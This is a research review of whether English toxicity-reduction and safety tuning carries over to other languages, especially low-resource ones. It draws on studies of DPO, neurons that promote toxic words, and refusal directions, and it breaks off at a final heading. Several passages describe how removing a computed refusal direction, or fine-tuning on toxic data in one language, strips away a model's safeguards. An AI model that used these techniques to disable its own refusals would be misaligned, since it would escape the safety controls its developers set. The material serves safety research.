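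Neplenbroek and colleagues are more cautious than Li and colleagues. Because toxicity training in English can make a model less fluent in other languages and less likely to respond in them, they recommend reducing toxicity in the language people will use, particularly if that language has little training text.

The evidence has not grown much since. In a June 2026 review of the field, Dan and colleagues wrote that preference tuning can transfer between languages, though results vary by language, and cited only these two studies for it. Neither study tested a model newer than 2024. The review also describes how Poppi and colleagues (2025) trained multilingual models on a small toxic dataset in one language and weakened their safety in others. This makes it more plausible that training to reduce toxicity also carries over between languages.

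### Training on non-toxic text alone

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether toxic examples were needed to make the models less toxic. They trained the same models on only the preferred continuations from the English pairs, and separately on 95,000 non-toxic comments from news sites. Both kinds of training increased toxicity. This is surprising because Gehman and colleagues had reduced GPT-2's toxicity by training it on non-toxic documents. The results may differ because Neplenbroek and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, and training on ordinary text undid some of the developers' earlier safety training.

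Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, studied this kind of training across Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They trained four models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, then asked them to complete toxic sentences in several languages. They also tried smaller samples and training on all the languages together. They count 392 configurations, but their breakdowns of this number are inconsistent.

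The table shows how AT changed on toxic sentences held out from training. Each figure is an average over seven test languages, and a minus sign means toxicity fell. The column headings in the published tables do not match the study's list of languages, so results for individual test languages are hard to use.

| Training language | Aya Expanse 8B | Aya 23 8B | BLOOM 7.1B | mT5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
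| None (starting AT) | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.199 | 0.263 |
| Spanish | −0.106 | −0.113 | −0.080 | −0.159 |
| German | −0.097 | −0.047 | −0.071 | −0.162 |
| Arabic | −0.036 | −0.010 | −0.023 | −0.174 |
| Russian | −0.016 | +0.013 | −0.076 | −0.164 |
| English | +0.029 | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.162 |
| Hindi | +0.079 | +0.030 | +0.033 | −0.166 |
| Chinese | +0.101 | +0.099 | −0.052 | −0.169 |

Spanish and German training reduced toxicity across languages in all four models, so some transfer occurred. English training did not help in three of the four. In Beniwal and colleagues' table, toxicity rises by about 0.02 with English training and falls by about 0.02 with Arabic training. In their discussion, they attribute that fall to English and list it among the languages that worked best.

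They conclude that training in Indo-European languages transfers better than training in other languages, and they point to similar scripts and to how much of each language is in a model's training data. Some results don't fit this explanation. Hindi is an Indo-European language, but training on it increased toxicity in three models. English shares its script with Spanish and German and is plentiful in training data, but training in English did much worse than training in either.

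Some of the reductions in toxicity may also reflect damage to the models. In mT5-large, toxicity fell by nearly the same amount whatever the training language, while perplexity rose in six of the seven test languages and more than doubled in four. Spanish training roughly tripled Aya Expanse's average perplexity, from 36 to 115. German training is better evidence of useful transfer, because it reduced Aya Expanse's toxicity almost as much as Spanish training did and also lowered its average perplexity.

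English training also had an odd effect on harmless prompts, doubling Aya Expanse's AT on neutral sentences from 0.105 to 0.210. Together with the results of Neplenbroek and colleagues, this suggests that the transfer Li and colleagues found depends on training that shows the model what to avoid, not only good examples in English.

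## The case that it falls short outside the best-resourced languages

Many researchers doubt that training done mainly in English protects speakers of other languages equally well. Jain and colleagues argue that developers focus overwhelmingly on English when they test for toxicity and try to reduce it, which leaves responses in other languages less safe. They consider the toxicity they measured outside English strong evidence of a gap, even in capable models. Dan and colleagues conclude that safety transfers unreliably between languages, because methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with few resources or complex word forms.

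These researchers don't claim that tuning does nothing outside English, only that it does less there or costs more.

### Toxicity by resource level

Jain and colleagues found that AT rose as resource level fell in the two models below. They classed seven languages as high-resource and nine as medium-resource, but only Indonesian as low-resource.

| Model | Measure | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
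| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AT | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Toxicity probability | 26.4% | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| Aya-101 | AT | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| Aya-101 | Toxicity probability | 34.0% | 35.0% | 39.4% |

The differences in average toxicity (AT) are small. GPT-3.5-Turbo's AT was 0.019 (about 10%) higher in Indonesian than in the high-resource group, and Aya-101's was 0.033 (18%) higher. With 5,000 prompts per language, gaps of this size are unlikely to be sampling error. But the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so Cohen's d is only about 0.09 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.17 for Aya-101. Jain and colleagues treated a d below 0.1 as no considerable difference when they compared preference-tuning methods.

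GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity (EMT) were both highest in the medium-resource group, so they do not follow the gradient across resource levels. Its toxicity probability in Indonesian was less than one percentage point above that of the high-resource group.

Individual languages fit the gradient even less well. The multilingual models were least toxic in Russian and Dutch and highly toxic in Hindi and Czech, although all four are in class 4. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models do badly in Hindi because most training collections contain relatively little of it and developers have not done safety training in it. If they are right, a language's class is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Among the resource groups, the medium-resource group had the lowest AT in four of the five BLOOMZ models.

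This comparison also provides little evidence about preference tuning. GPT-3.5-Turbo is the only preference-tuned model in it, and without its base model we cannot tell whether the gradient existed before tuning.

### Tuned versions of Mistral 7B in Italian

Comparing tuned models with their base model avoids that problem. Jain and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, and several versions that developers tuned from it.

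| Model | AT in English, French, German and Spanish | AT in Italian | Toxicity probability in the four languages | Toxicity probability in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.273 | 0.237 | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.220 | 0.251 | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| Mistral Instruct 7B v0.1 | 0.184 | 0.197 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B Anthropic | 0.175 | 0.184 | 24.8% | 23.8% |

Zephyr 7B, a preference-tuned model, is the clearest case of poor transfer. Its average toxicity (AT) rose in Italian, so its transfer ratio is about −0.30.

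On the other two metrics, Zephyr's toxicity fell in Italian. Toxicity probability fell by 14%, compared with 30% in the other four languages, and EMT fell by 11%, compared with 24%. The transfer ratio is 0.48 on both. AT can rise while the worst continuations improve if tuning makes a prompt's ten continuations more alike, with fewer extremely toxic ones but fewer entirely clean ones. Whether tuning made Zephyr more toxic in Italian therefore depends on the metric, but on all three it helped Italian less than half as much as the other languages.

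The other two tuned versions did better, with transfer ratios for AT of 0.52 for Mistral Instruct v0.1 and 0.62 for Mistral 7B Anthropic, but these are still well below the 0.81 to 0.94 of the Llama 2 and StableLM models. Something about Mistral 7B or how developers tuned it seems to have made transfer to Italian harder.

The pattern in Italian is more consistent across the two families. Before tuning, Mistral 7B and the two Llama 2 base models were all less toxic in Italian than in the other four languages. After tuning, every version with 7 or 13 billion parameters was more toxic in Italian, by between 0.005 and 0.033. This is probably the best evidence in the PTP results that tuning works less well outside the best-resourced languages, but the differences are small and come from only one language.

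Models switching languages may also explain some of the difference. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a later version of Mistral Instruct continued non-English prompts in the same language only 30% of the time. If Zephyr also tended to answer Italian prompts in English, its Italian score partly measures English text.

Jain and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared two versions of Gemma 7B. AI feedback worked better in English, but human feedback worked better in other languages. They suggest that prompts in other languages were unlike anything in the English-only preference data, and that DPO, which produced the AI-feedback version, can weaken a model's multilingual abilities. If so, developers who choose a method by its English results could choose the wrong one for other languages.

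The detailed results give this only weak support. The two versions had almost the same AT, and in the medium-resource group the AI-feedback version had the lower toxicity probability (14.0% versus 16.8%). Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that the preference data did not specifically target toxicity, so the comparison is a poor test of what English toxicity training can do.

PTP includes two pairs of models in which developers tuned a model for a language other than English. AT fell by 43% from OpenHathi to Airavata in Hindi, and by 49% from Swallow 7B to its instruction-tuned version in Japanese. Toxicity probability fell by only 21% and 13%, respectively. Llama 2-Chat's reductions in Italian were larger than these, so tuning in the target language does not guarantee better results than relying on transfer. The models and training data differ too much to support a stronger conclusion.

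### How far English DPO carried over in later models

Neplenbroek and colleagues found transfer from English when they repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on later models, but they advise against relying on it. They first tested seven instruction-tuned models and dropped three that often switched out of the prompt's language, even when continuing harmless sentences. One of these, Llama 3 8B, stayed in the right language only 15% of the time, compared with 72% to 83% for the four models they kept. The results therefore apply to models that were already fairly good at other languages.

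The table shows EMT before and after DPO. The last column gives the correlation across languages between the change in toxicity and each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Neplenbroek and colleagues used this share to estimate how much of each language was in a model's training data. A negative correlation means toxicity tended to fall further in languages with more text.

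| Model | English, before | Other languages, before | Other languages, after | Relative reduction in other languages | Correlation with share of web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 41% | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.677 | 0.472 | 0.284 | 40% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.624 | 0.539 | 0.341 | 37% | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.442 | 11% | −0.30 |

Gemma 2 improved far less than the other three models, but Neplenbroek and colleagues report that its changes in English looked similar to those in other languages. So DPO may have had little effect on Gemma 2 in any language, rather than an effect in English that failed to transfer to other languages.

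The link with training data appears in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not in the Aya models. It was stronger in the base versions of Gemma 2 (−0.60) and Llama 3.1 (−0.44). Correlations across so few languages are rough, but the exception makes sense because Aya's developers deliberately trained the models on 23 languages, including every language in this test except Swedish. A language's share of the web is therefore a worse guide to how much of it their training data contains. If that explanation is right, developers can at least partly prevent poor transfer by training on more languages from the start.

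The starting scores count against the view that models are simply more toxic in languages with fewer resources. All seven models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested were more toxic in English, although their paper begins by observing that models tend to show more toxicity in other languages. This may be because the adapted RTP-LX prompts are milder than the English ones, or because the classifier detects English abuse more readily. PTP would hide some of these differences, because Jain and colleagues chose documents with a similar spread of toxicity scores in each language.

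Neplenbroek and colleagues' main objection to relying on transfer is that whenever reductions in toxicity or bias carried over to other languages, at least one measure of the model's ability to write in those languages got worse. Some of this decline is not specific to those languages, since DPO also made the instruction-tuned models less fluent in English. But switching languages mainly affects people who don't write in English. Like Llama 3.1, the base version of Gemma 2 did this much more often after DPO. A Dutch speaker who gets a polite answer in English is safer from abuse but still gets worse service.

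### Hateful replies in Singapore's languages

Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, tested models in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore. Malay and Tamil are in class 3. The researchers built their dataset, SGToxicGuard, starting from 1,581 to 2,563 hateful statements per language, taken from existing collections for testing hate speech detectors.

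In one task, the model had to reply to a hateful statement in a conversation. In another, it had to rewrite the statement as an engaging tweet with the same meaning. A safe model should refuse this second request or answer it without hate. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, classified each response as hateful or not. The table shows the percentage of hateful responses when the prompt contained no examples.

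| Model | Task | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Conversation | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Conversation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| SEA-LION v2 | Conversation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
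| SeaLLM v3 7B | Conversation | 2.9 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Tweet | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tweet | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tweet | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Tweet | 11.9 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| SEA-LION v2 | Tweet | 10.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SeaLLM v3 7B | Tweet | 9.4 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |

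In conversation, most models rarely gave hateful replies in any language. Hu and colleagues write that the rates were lowest in English, but SEA-LION did slightly better in Singlish and Tamil, and SeaLLM did better in Malay. Developers tuned both models for Southeast Asian languages, but that did not reliably make them safer, since SeaLLM had the highest rate of hateful replies in Tamil.

The tweets show a much larger gap. English had the lowest rate in all six models, averaging 11%, compared with 45% in Tamil and 35% in Malay. But the average was 36% in Chinese, a class 5 language, and 43% in Singlish, which shares much of its vocabulary with English. Hu and colleagues see a strong link between low resources and toxicity, but their numbers look to me more like a divide between standard English and the other languages.

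The judge's assessments call for some caution because GPT-4o mini
assessed its own responses as well as those of the other models, and it may be less accurate in Tamil than in English. Hu and colleagues checked a subset by hand and found that its judgments largely agreed with people's. They did not test any base models, so the results cannot show how much tuning helped in each language.

### What the 2026 reviews conclude

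In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies published between 2021 and 2025. A dominant finding was that models are usually safer in English than in other languages. They also found that small models tuned for a particular language were often safer than larger multilingual ones, which supports the argument for working in the target language.

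Only 11 of these 43 studies proposed a way to reduce harm, and most just measured existing models. Of the datasets Krasnodębska and colleagues examined, 90% included at least one class 5 (best-resourced) language, but only 28% included a class 2 language and 8% a class 0 (least-resourced) language. The literature therefore provides much more evidence about gaps between English and languages such as Chinese or French than about languages with almost no text online.

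In a second review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) selected 50 studies from about 1,500 and concluded that safety behaviour learned in high-resource languages often degrades in other languages. They report that several studies identify the main bottleneck as the amount of pretraining data in a language. In one of these studies, by Shen and colleagues (2024), safety training helped mainly in languages that were well represented in pretraining. African languages had especially few benchmarks.

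The review also reports that Lim and colleagues (2025) reduced toxicity in Singlish by 99% using supervised training and KTO in that variety. Singlish is close to English, so this does not show that the same approach would work in Hausa or Yoruba, but it suggests that high toxicity in a less-resourced variety isn't inevitable.

Much of the evidence from Lemofouet and colleagues is about whether models refuse harmful requests. This matters for the disagreement with Li and colleagues, whose claim is only about how models continue a text.

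### Continuing toxic text and refusing harmful requests

A model can become less toxic by making insults less probable or by continuing an abusive prompt as if it were a quotation in a news report. To refuse a request, it has to recognise that the user wants something harmful and give a different kind of answer. A model can produce toxic text without producing harmful text, or the reverse. A diary entry full of swearing is toxic but may harm no one, and polite instructions for committing a crime are harmful but not toxic.

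Jain and colleagues compared Perspective API with Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on English prompts and continuations. The scores correlated fairly strongly (0.78), but the two classifiers disagreed sharply on some texts. Llama Guard gave a continuation advertising marijuana seeds a score of 0.93, while Perspective API gave it 0.08. For an angry, profane account of a bad day, Llama Guard's score was 0.01 and Perspective API's was 0.93.

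Llama Guard also rated two-thirds of PTP's English prompts as safe, and it put 94% of those it flagged in its sexual content category. Only a few dozen prompts involved planning crimes or illegal drugs. PTP's prompts are therefore quite different from the requests that refusal studies use.

Dan and colleagues nevertheless treat safety failures and the production of toxic text as the same problem. This works when a user asks for something toxic, such as a hateful tweet, because refusing the request also prevents the toxicity. It works less well for evidence about other harmful requests, which they also use to argue that protection is weaker in lower-resource languages. That evidence can't settle whether models' tendency to continue an insult with more insults falls less in those languages.

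*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 79% in medium-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. They still answered harmless requests. The models' internal activity usually distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in all 23 languages, so the models often seem to have detected the harm without refusing. Lowering the probability of abusive words may not require the extra step from detection to refusal, which would be one reason for training against toxicity to transfer better than refusal.

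Hu and colleagues' results fit this distinction, although neither of their tasks is the same as continuing a text. GPT-4o mini gave almost no hateful replies in Tamil conversations but wrote hateful tweets in 45% of cases. Both tasks used statements from the same collection, so the difference must come largely from the tasks themselves. The model could answer decently in conversation without going against an instruction, but in the tweet task it had to resist one.

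A third task gave a similar result. Hu and colleagues removed the name of the targeted group from hateful statements and asked models to fill in the blank, with "I am not sure" as one of the options. GPT-4o mini chose a vulnerable group in 3% of English cases and 73% of Tamil ones. Its other English answers all matched none of the options, and many were probably refusals.

The two sides have also studied different training and languages. Li and colleagues trained directly on toxicity pairs, while the developers of Zephyr and Gemma used broader preference data, so it is not surprising that Zephyr and Gemma improved less. Apart from Indonesian, every language in the before-and-after toxicity experiments is in class 4 or 5. The reviews' most worrying findings concern languages lower on the scale, for which no one in this literature has compared a base model's toxic continuations with those of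 the same model after English preference tuning.

Even a low toxicity score in those languages may reflect a failure to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models understood the harmful requests they received. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly summarised 99% of the requests in English, but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. Harmful responses were less common in the lower-resource languages, at 53% compared with 64% in English. The decrease came from requests the models had not understood, and when they did understand, they were about as harmful as in English.

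The same could happen with toxicity. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest AT of the multilingual models in PTP. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because its continuations were poor and short, averaging 96 characters compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model that can barely write Yoruba may produce few recognisable insults in it, and could become more toxic as its Yoruba improves.

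## Why the reduction reaches some languages more than others

Both sides agree that English training reduces toxicity more in some languages than in others, but they disagree about why. Li and colleagues argue that the same neurons promote toxic words in many languages, so weakening them through English training reduces toxicity in all of those languages, though less in ones the model represents differently from English. Two accounts from 2026 address a related failure, in which models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages. According to one, the models detect the harm but still answer. According to the other, prompts in these languages connect only weakly to what the models learned about safety in English.

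### How a neuron promotes toxic words

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

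Li and colleagues write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

$$
\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = f(k_j \cdot x)
$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector and $n$ is the number of neurons per layer (8,192 in mGPT). Each neuron has a key vector $k_j$, which determines when it responds, and a value vector $v_j$, which determines what it contributes. The product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to the key, and the function $f$ turns this product into the neuron's activation, $a_j$. The layer then adds each value vector, scaled by its neuron's activation.

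Adding a value vector makes some tokens more likely. Researchers can list those tokens by applying the model's final conversion step to the vector alone. One value vector in mGPT makes pornographic terms in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian more likely.

This suggests how English training could affect Spanish. If a Spanish insult produces nearly the same $x$ as its English translation, the same keys respond to both, so training that weakens their response to the English insult also weakens their response to the Spanish one. Less of the effect should carry over to languages whose vectors differ more from the English ones.

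### The 36 neurons in mGPT

To find toxic neurons, Li and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that averages the model's last-layer vectors for a text and estimates the probability that the text is toxic. They trained it on 90% of a Jigsaw collection of 15,294 toxic and 144,277 non-toxic English comments. It classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly, but calling every comment non-toxic would be right about 90% of the time. On a separate test set, its AUC was 0.862. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

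The probe is a vector, so Li and colleagues could rank all 196,608 of mGPT's value vectors by how closely their directions matched the probe's. They kept the top 100 as candidates. They then had mGPT continue the English RTP-LX prompts and kept only the candidates whose neurons had an average activation above zero over the next 20 tokens, which left 36.

The selection is somewhat noisy. Many of the 36 value vectors promote words about sex, crime or insults, often in several languages. But Li and colleagues could not assign a toxic theme to at least nine of them, including one that mostly promotes single capital letters.

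They then lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, about 0.02% of mGPT's MLP neurons, by a fixed amount while the model generated text. AT across the 17 languages fell by 82%, from 0.175 to 0.032. They had chosen the neurons using only English text, so an effect in other languages was not guaranteed.

Li and colleagues don't report how fluent the edited model was or what happened when they edited 36 random neurons, so some of the fall in toxicity could come from general damage to the model. General damage is a weaker explanation for the result of a smaller experiment, in which they raised the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content and gave mGPT the prompt "I want to" in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The continuations, which had been harmless, became obscene in all four languages.

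Finally, Li and colleagues found that the 36 neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages before DPO, and that their average activation was lower in all 17 languages afterward. They conclude that DPO transfers between languages because it suppresses these shared neurons. They ran all the neuron experiments on mGPT, so they did not show that the larger models in their study work the same way.

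### How much of DPO's effect these neurons explain

Lowering the neurons' activations by hand shows that they can cause toxicity, but not that DPO works mainly by lowering them, since DPO may lower them only slightly and also change many other neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation of DPO in four other models, using the same number of English preference pairs and 1,199 English prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity.

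In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as full DPO did. The table shows average toxicity scores from Detoxify, an open classifier.

| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect from the 256 neurons |
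|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |

Most of the effect came from small changes spread over the whole network. Slightly more than half of all MLP neurons (52% to 58%) changed in a way that reduced toxicity, and the rest changed in the opposite way. Some of the helpful changes weakened neurons that pointed towards toxicity, and others strengthened neurons that pointed away from it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful changes into the original models, the reduction in toxicity was 85% to 121% of the reduction from DPO.

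This seriously weakens the claim that suppressing a few dozen neurons explains the transfer. mGPT might be an exception, but Li and colleagues did not run this test on it. Shared representations could still explain the transfer more broadly. Every neuron's activation depends on $x$, so thousands of small changes learned from English insults should also affect an insult in another language if the model represents it similarly. The transfer would then depend on how similar the two languages' vectors are overall, and Li and colleagues measured something close to that.

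### Predicting the reduction from sentence retrieval

Li and colleagues used bilingual sentence retrieval as their measure. They took 200 toxic prompts from RTP-LX that exist in every language and recorded the model's vector for each version. They then matched each non-English prompt, such as a Korean one, to the English prompt with the most similar vector and checked whether it was the correct translation. Accuracy is high when the model represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way. They calculated accuracy at every layer and averaged the results.

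After English DPO, EMT fell by a larger percentage in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 for BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 for BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Other parts of the explanation were tested on fewer models.

With only seventeen languages, the correlations are imprecise. If the languages are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.38 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.73, and about 0.15 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.59. The data therefore support a positive relationship but can't show that it is stronger in one model than in another. The languages also aren't really independent. In mGPT, seven Romance and Germanic languages cluster together, with high retrieval accuracy and large reductions, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between this cluster and the other languages.

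The correlation also doesn't establish the cause. The languages in the cluster share an alphabet, many words and a typical word order with English. Czech also uses the Latin alphabet and, like English, is an Indo-European language, yet it did poorly. It is one of the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data, which suggests that the amount of training text matters, though one language isn't enough to be sure. More text probably improves both how well the model aligns the language with English and its general command of the language, and either could make DPO transfer better.

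A direct test would be to improve one language's alignment with English, keep the other conditions fixed, and repeat the DPO training. Without such a test, retrieval accuracy is best used as a quick way to predict where English training will work poorly. Even those predictions are uncertain for languages such as Yoruba, which are far outside the range that Li and colleagues studied.

### Models that register harm but do not refuse

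Researchers have studied refusal in lower-resource languages, partly because a refusal is easier to recognise than toxicity. Much of this work builds on the refusal direction, which researchers compute by subtracting a model's average internal vector for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Removing this direction from the model's vectors makes the model stop refusing.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction calculated from English also switched off refusals in the 13 other languages tested. Models refuse less often in some of these languages. The paper's explanation is that models often fail to separate harmful from harmless requests outside English, which leaves the refusal signal too weak.

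*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* disputes this. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. The low-resource languages, each with a share below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, machine-translated from the same English prompts.

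The models refused less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 95% to 70%, Llama's from 84% to 33% and Qwen's from 86% to 29%. GPT-4o mini judged the responses. Its judgments matched people's in 92.5% of 600 checked cases, and its errors more often overstated refusals than understated them.

The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each prompt by how far its vector extended in that direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and far above chance in all of them, including some where the model rarely refused. If the models did not represent harm in Amharic or Khmer, harmful and harmless prompts in those languages would have received similar scores.

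But harmful prompts also scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Although they still scored above harmless prompts in the same language, fewer reached the level at which the model usually refuses. Adding the direction to the model's vectors restored many refusals, but it had to be added in larger amounts for low-resource languages.

The researchers used this to build a correction method that adds or removes the direction based on the output of a small classifier, which they adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. In the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 10% to 13%.

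The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly, but the model still answered them after the method had added the direction. This problem was most extreme in Amharic, where the classifier recognised 84% of harmful prompts, yet Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful prompts after the direction had been added.

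The paper's title claims more than these results support. A harmfulness score that is lower than in English is itself a weaker representation, even if it still ranks prompts correctly. A high AUC shows that researchers can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the model's vectors, but not that the model uses this information. The two sets of prompts also came from different English collections, so part of the difference may reflect subject or style. The paper's narrower conclusion, that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, is well supported.

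### Weak links to English safety

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated harmful English questions into each language and had native speakers correct the translations. The speakers also wrote a second version of each question, adapted to how people in their community would ask it.

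For each language, the team subtracted the model's average vector for safe prompts from its average vector for harmful ones, as in the work on refusal directions. They then measured how much of the English difference reappeared in the other language:

$$
\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}} \times 100
$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{en}}$ is the difference in English and $r_{\ell}$ is the difference in the other language. A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the other language move as far along the English direction as English ones do, zero means they don't move along it at all, and a negative value means they move the opposite way. The table gives results for the literal translations at layer 16, roughly halfway through each model.

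| Language | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. Adapting the questions to local usage changed little.

Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of several standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The average was about 1%, which they interpret as the models failing to start a refusal in more than 98% of cases, but a model can refuse in many other words or in another language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports refusal rates for the same versions of Qwen and Llama, based on full responses to different harmful prompts. These rates are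 also low, but most are far above 1%: 23% for Qwen and 39% for Llama in Swahili, and 4% and 10% in Amharic.

The team describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that the models split Amharic text into many small fragments, which may distort its vectors before any safety-related processing.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in Amharic and Swahili, but their findings seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. A signal can be much weaker than in English and still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 points higher than harmless ones in English but only 1 point higher in Amharic, so the retained component is 10%. If the scores in each Amharic group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a random harmful prompt will still outscore a random harmless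 one about 92% of the time.

That can't account for the negative values, which make up half of the table. If harmful prompts score lower on average than safe ones, the direction will usually rank them the wrong way round. The choice of safe prompts is a more likely explanation. Oppong and colleagues took these from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a translation collection for Twi, and versions of the Aya instruction dataset for the other three languages. Their differences between harmful and safe prompts also reflect differences between the datasets, which could hide a shared safety signal. The other team avoided this by translating the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language. The choice of dataset doesn't explain everything, though, because the Hausa and Swahili safe prompts both came from Aya, and Llama's results for the two languages were very different.

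The choice of layer may matter too. In the experiments behind the action-failure account, removing the harmfulness direction had the most effect at layer 10 in Llama, while Oppong and colleagues' main results come from layer 16. In Qwen the most effective layer was 15, so the choice of layer probably explains little there.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) adds evidence that the choice of layer matters. It tested Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, which is in class 3, and in Bashkir and Tajik, which are in class 1. At layer 30, where the English refusal direction was most effective, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it, but the two were much more alike at layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the best match came earlier, at about layers 20 to 25, so measuring at only one layer could miss a similarity between languages.

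Ivanova's results also suggest that both accounts are partly right, to a degree that depends on the language. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless requests were also less separated in the lower-resource languages. On a scale where 1 means two tight, distant clusters and 0 means overlapping ones, the separation was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. These results cover one model and three languages besides English, and no native speaker checked the machine-translated prompts.

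The two accounts therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because both teams think models often understand a harmful request without connecting it to refusal. The evidence supports a weakened signal better than a missing one, and the signal seems to get weaker as the amount of text in a language falls.

### Whether findings about refusal apply to toxic text

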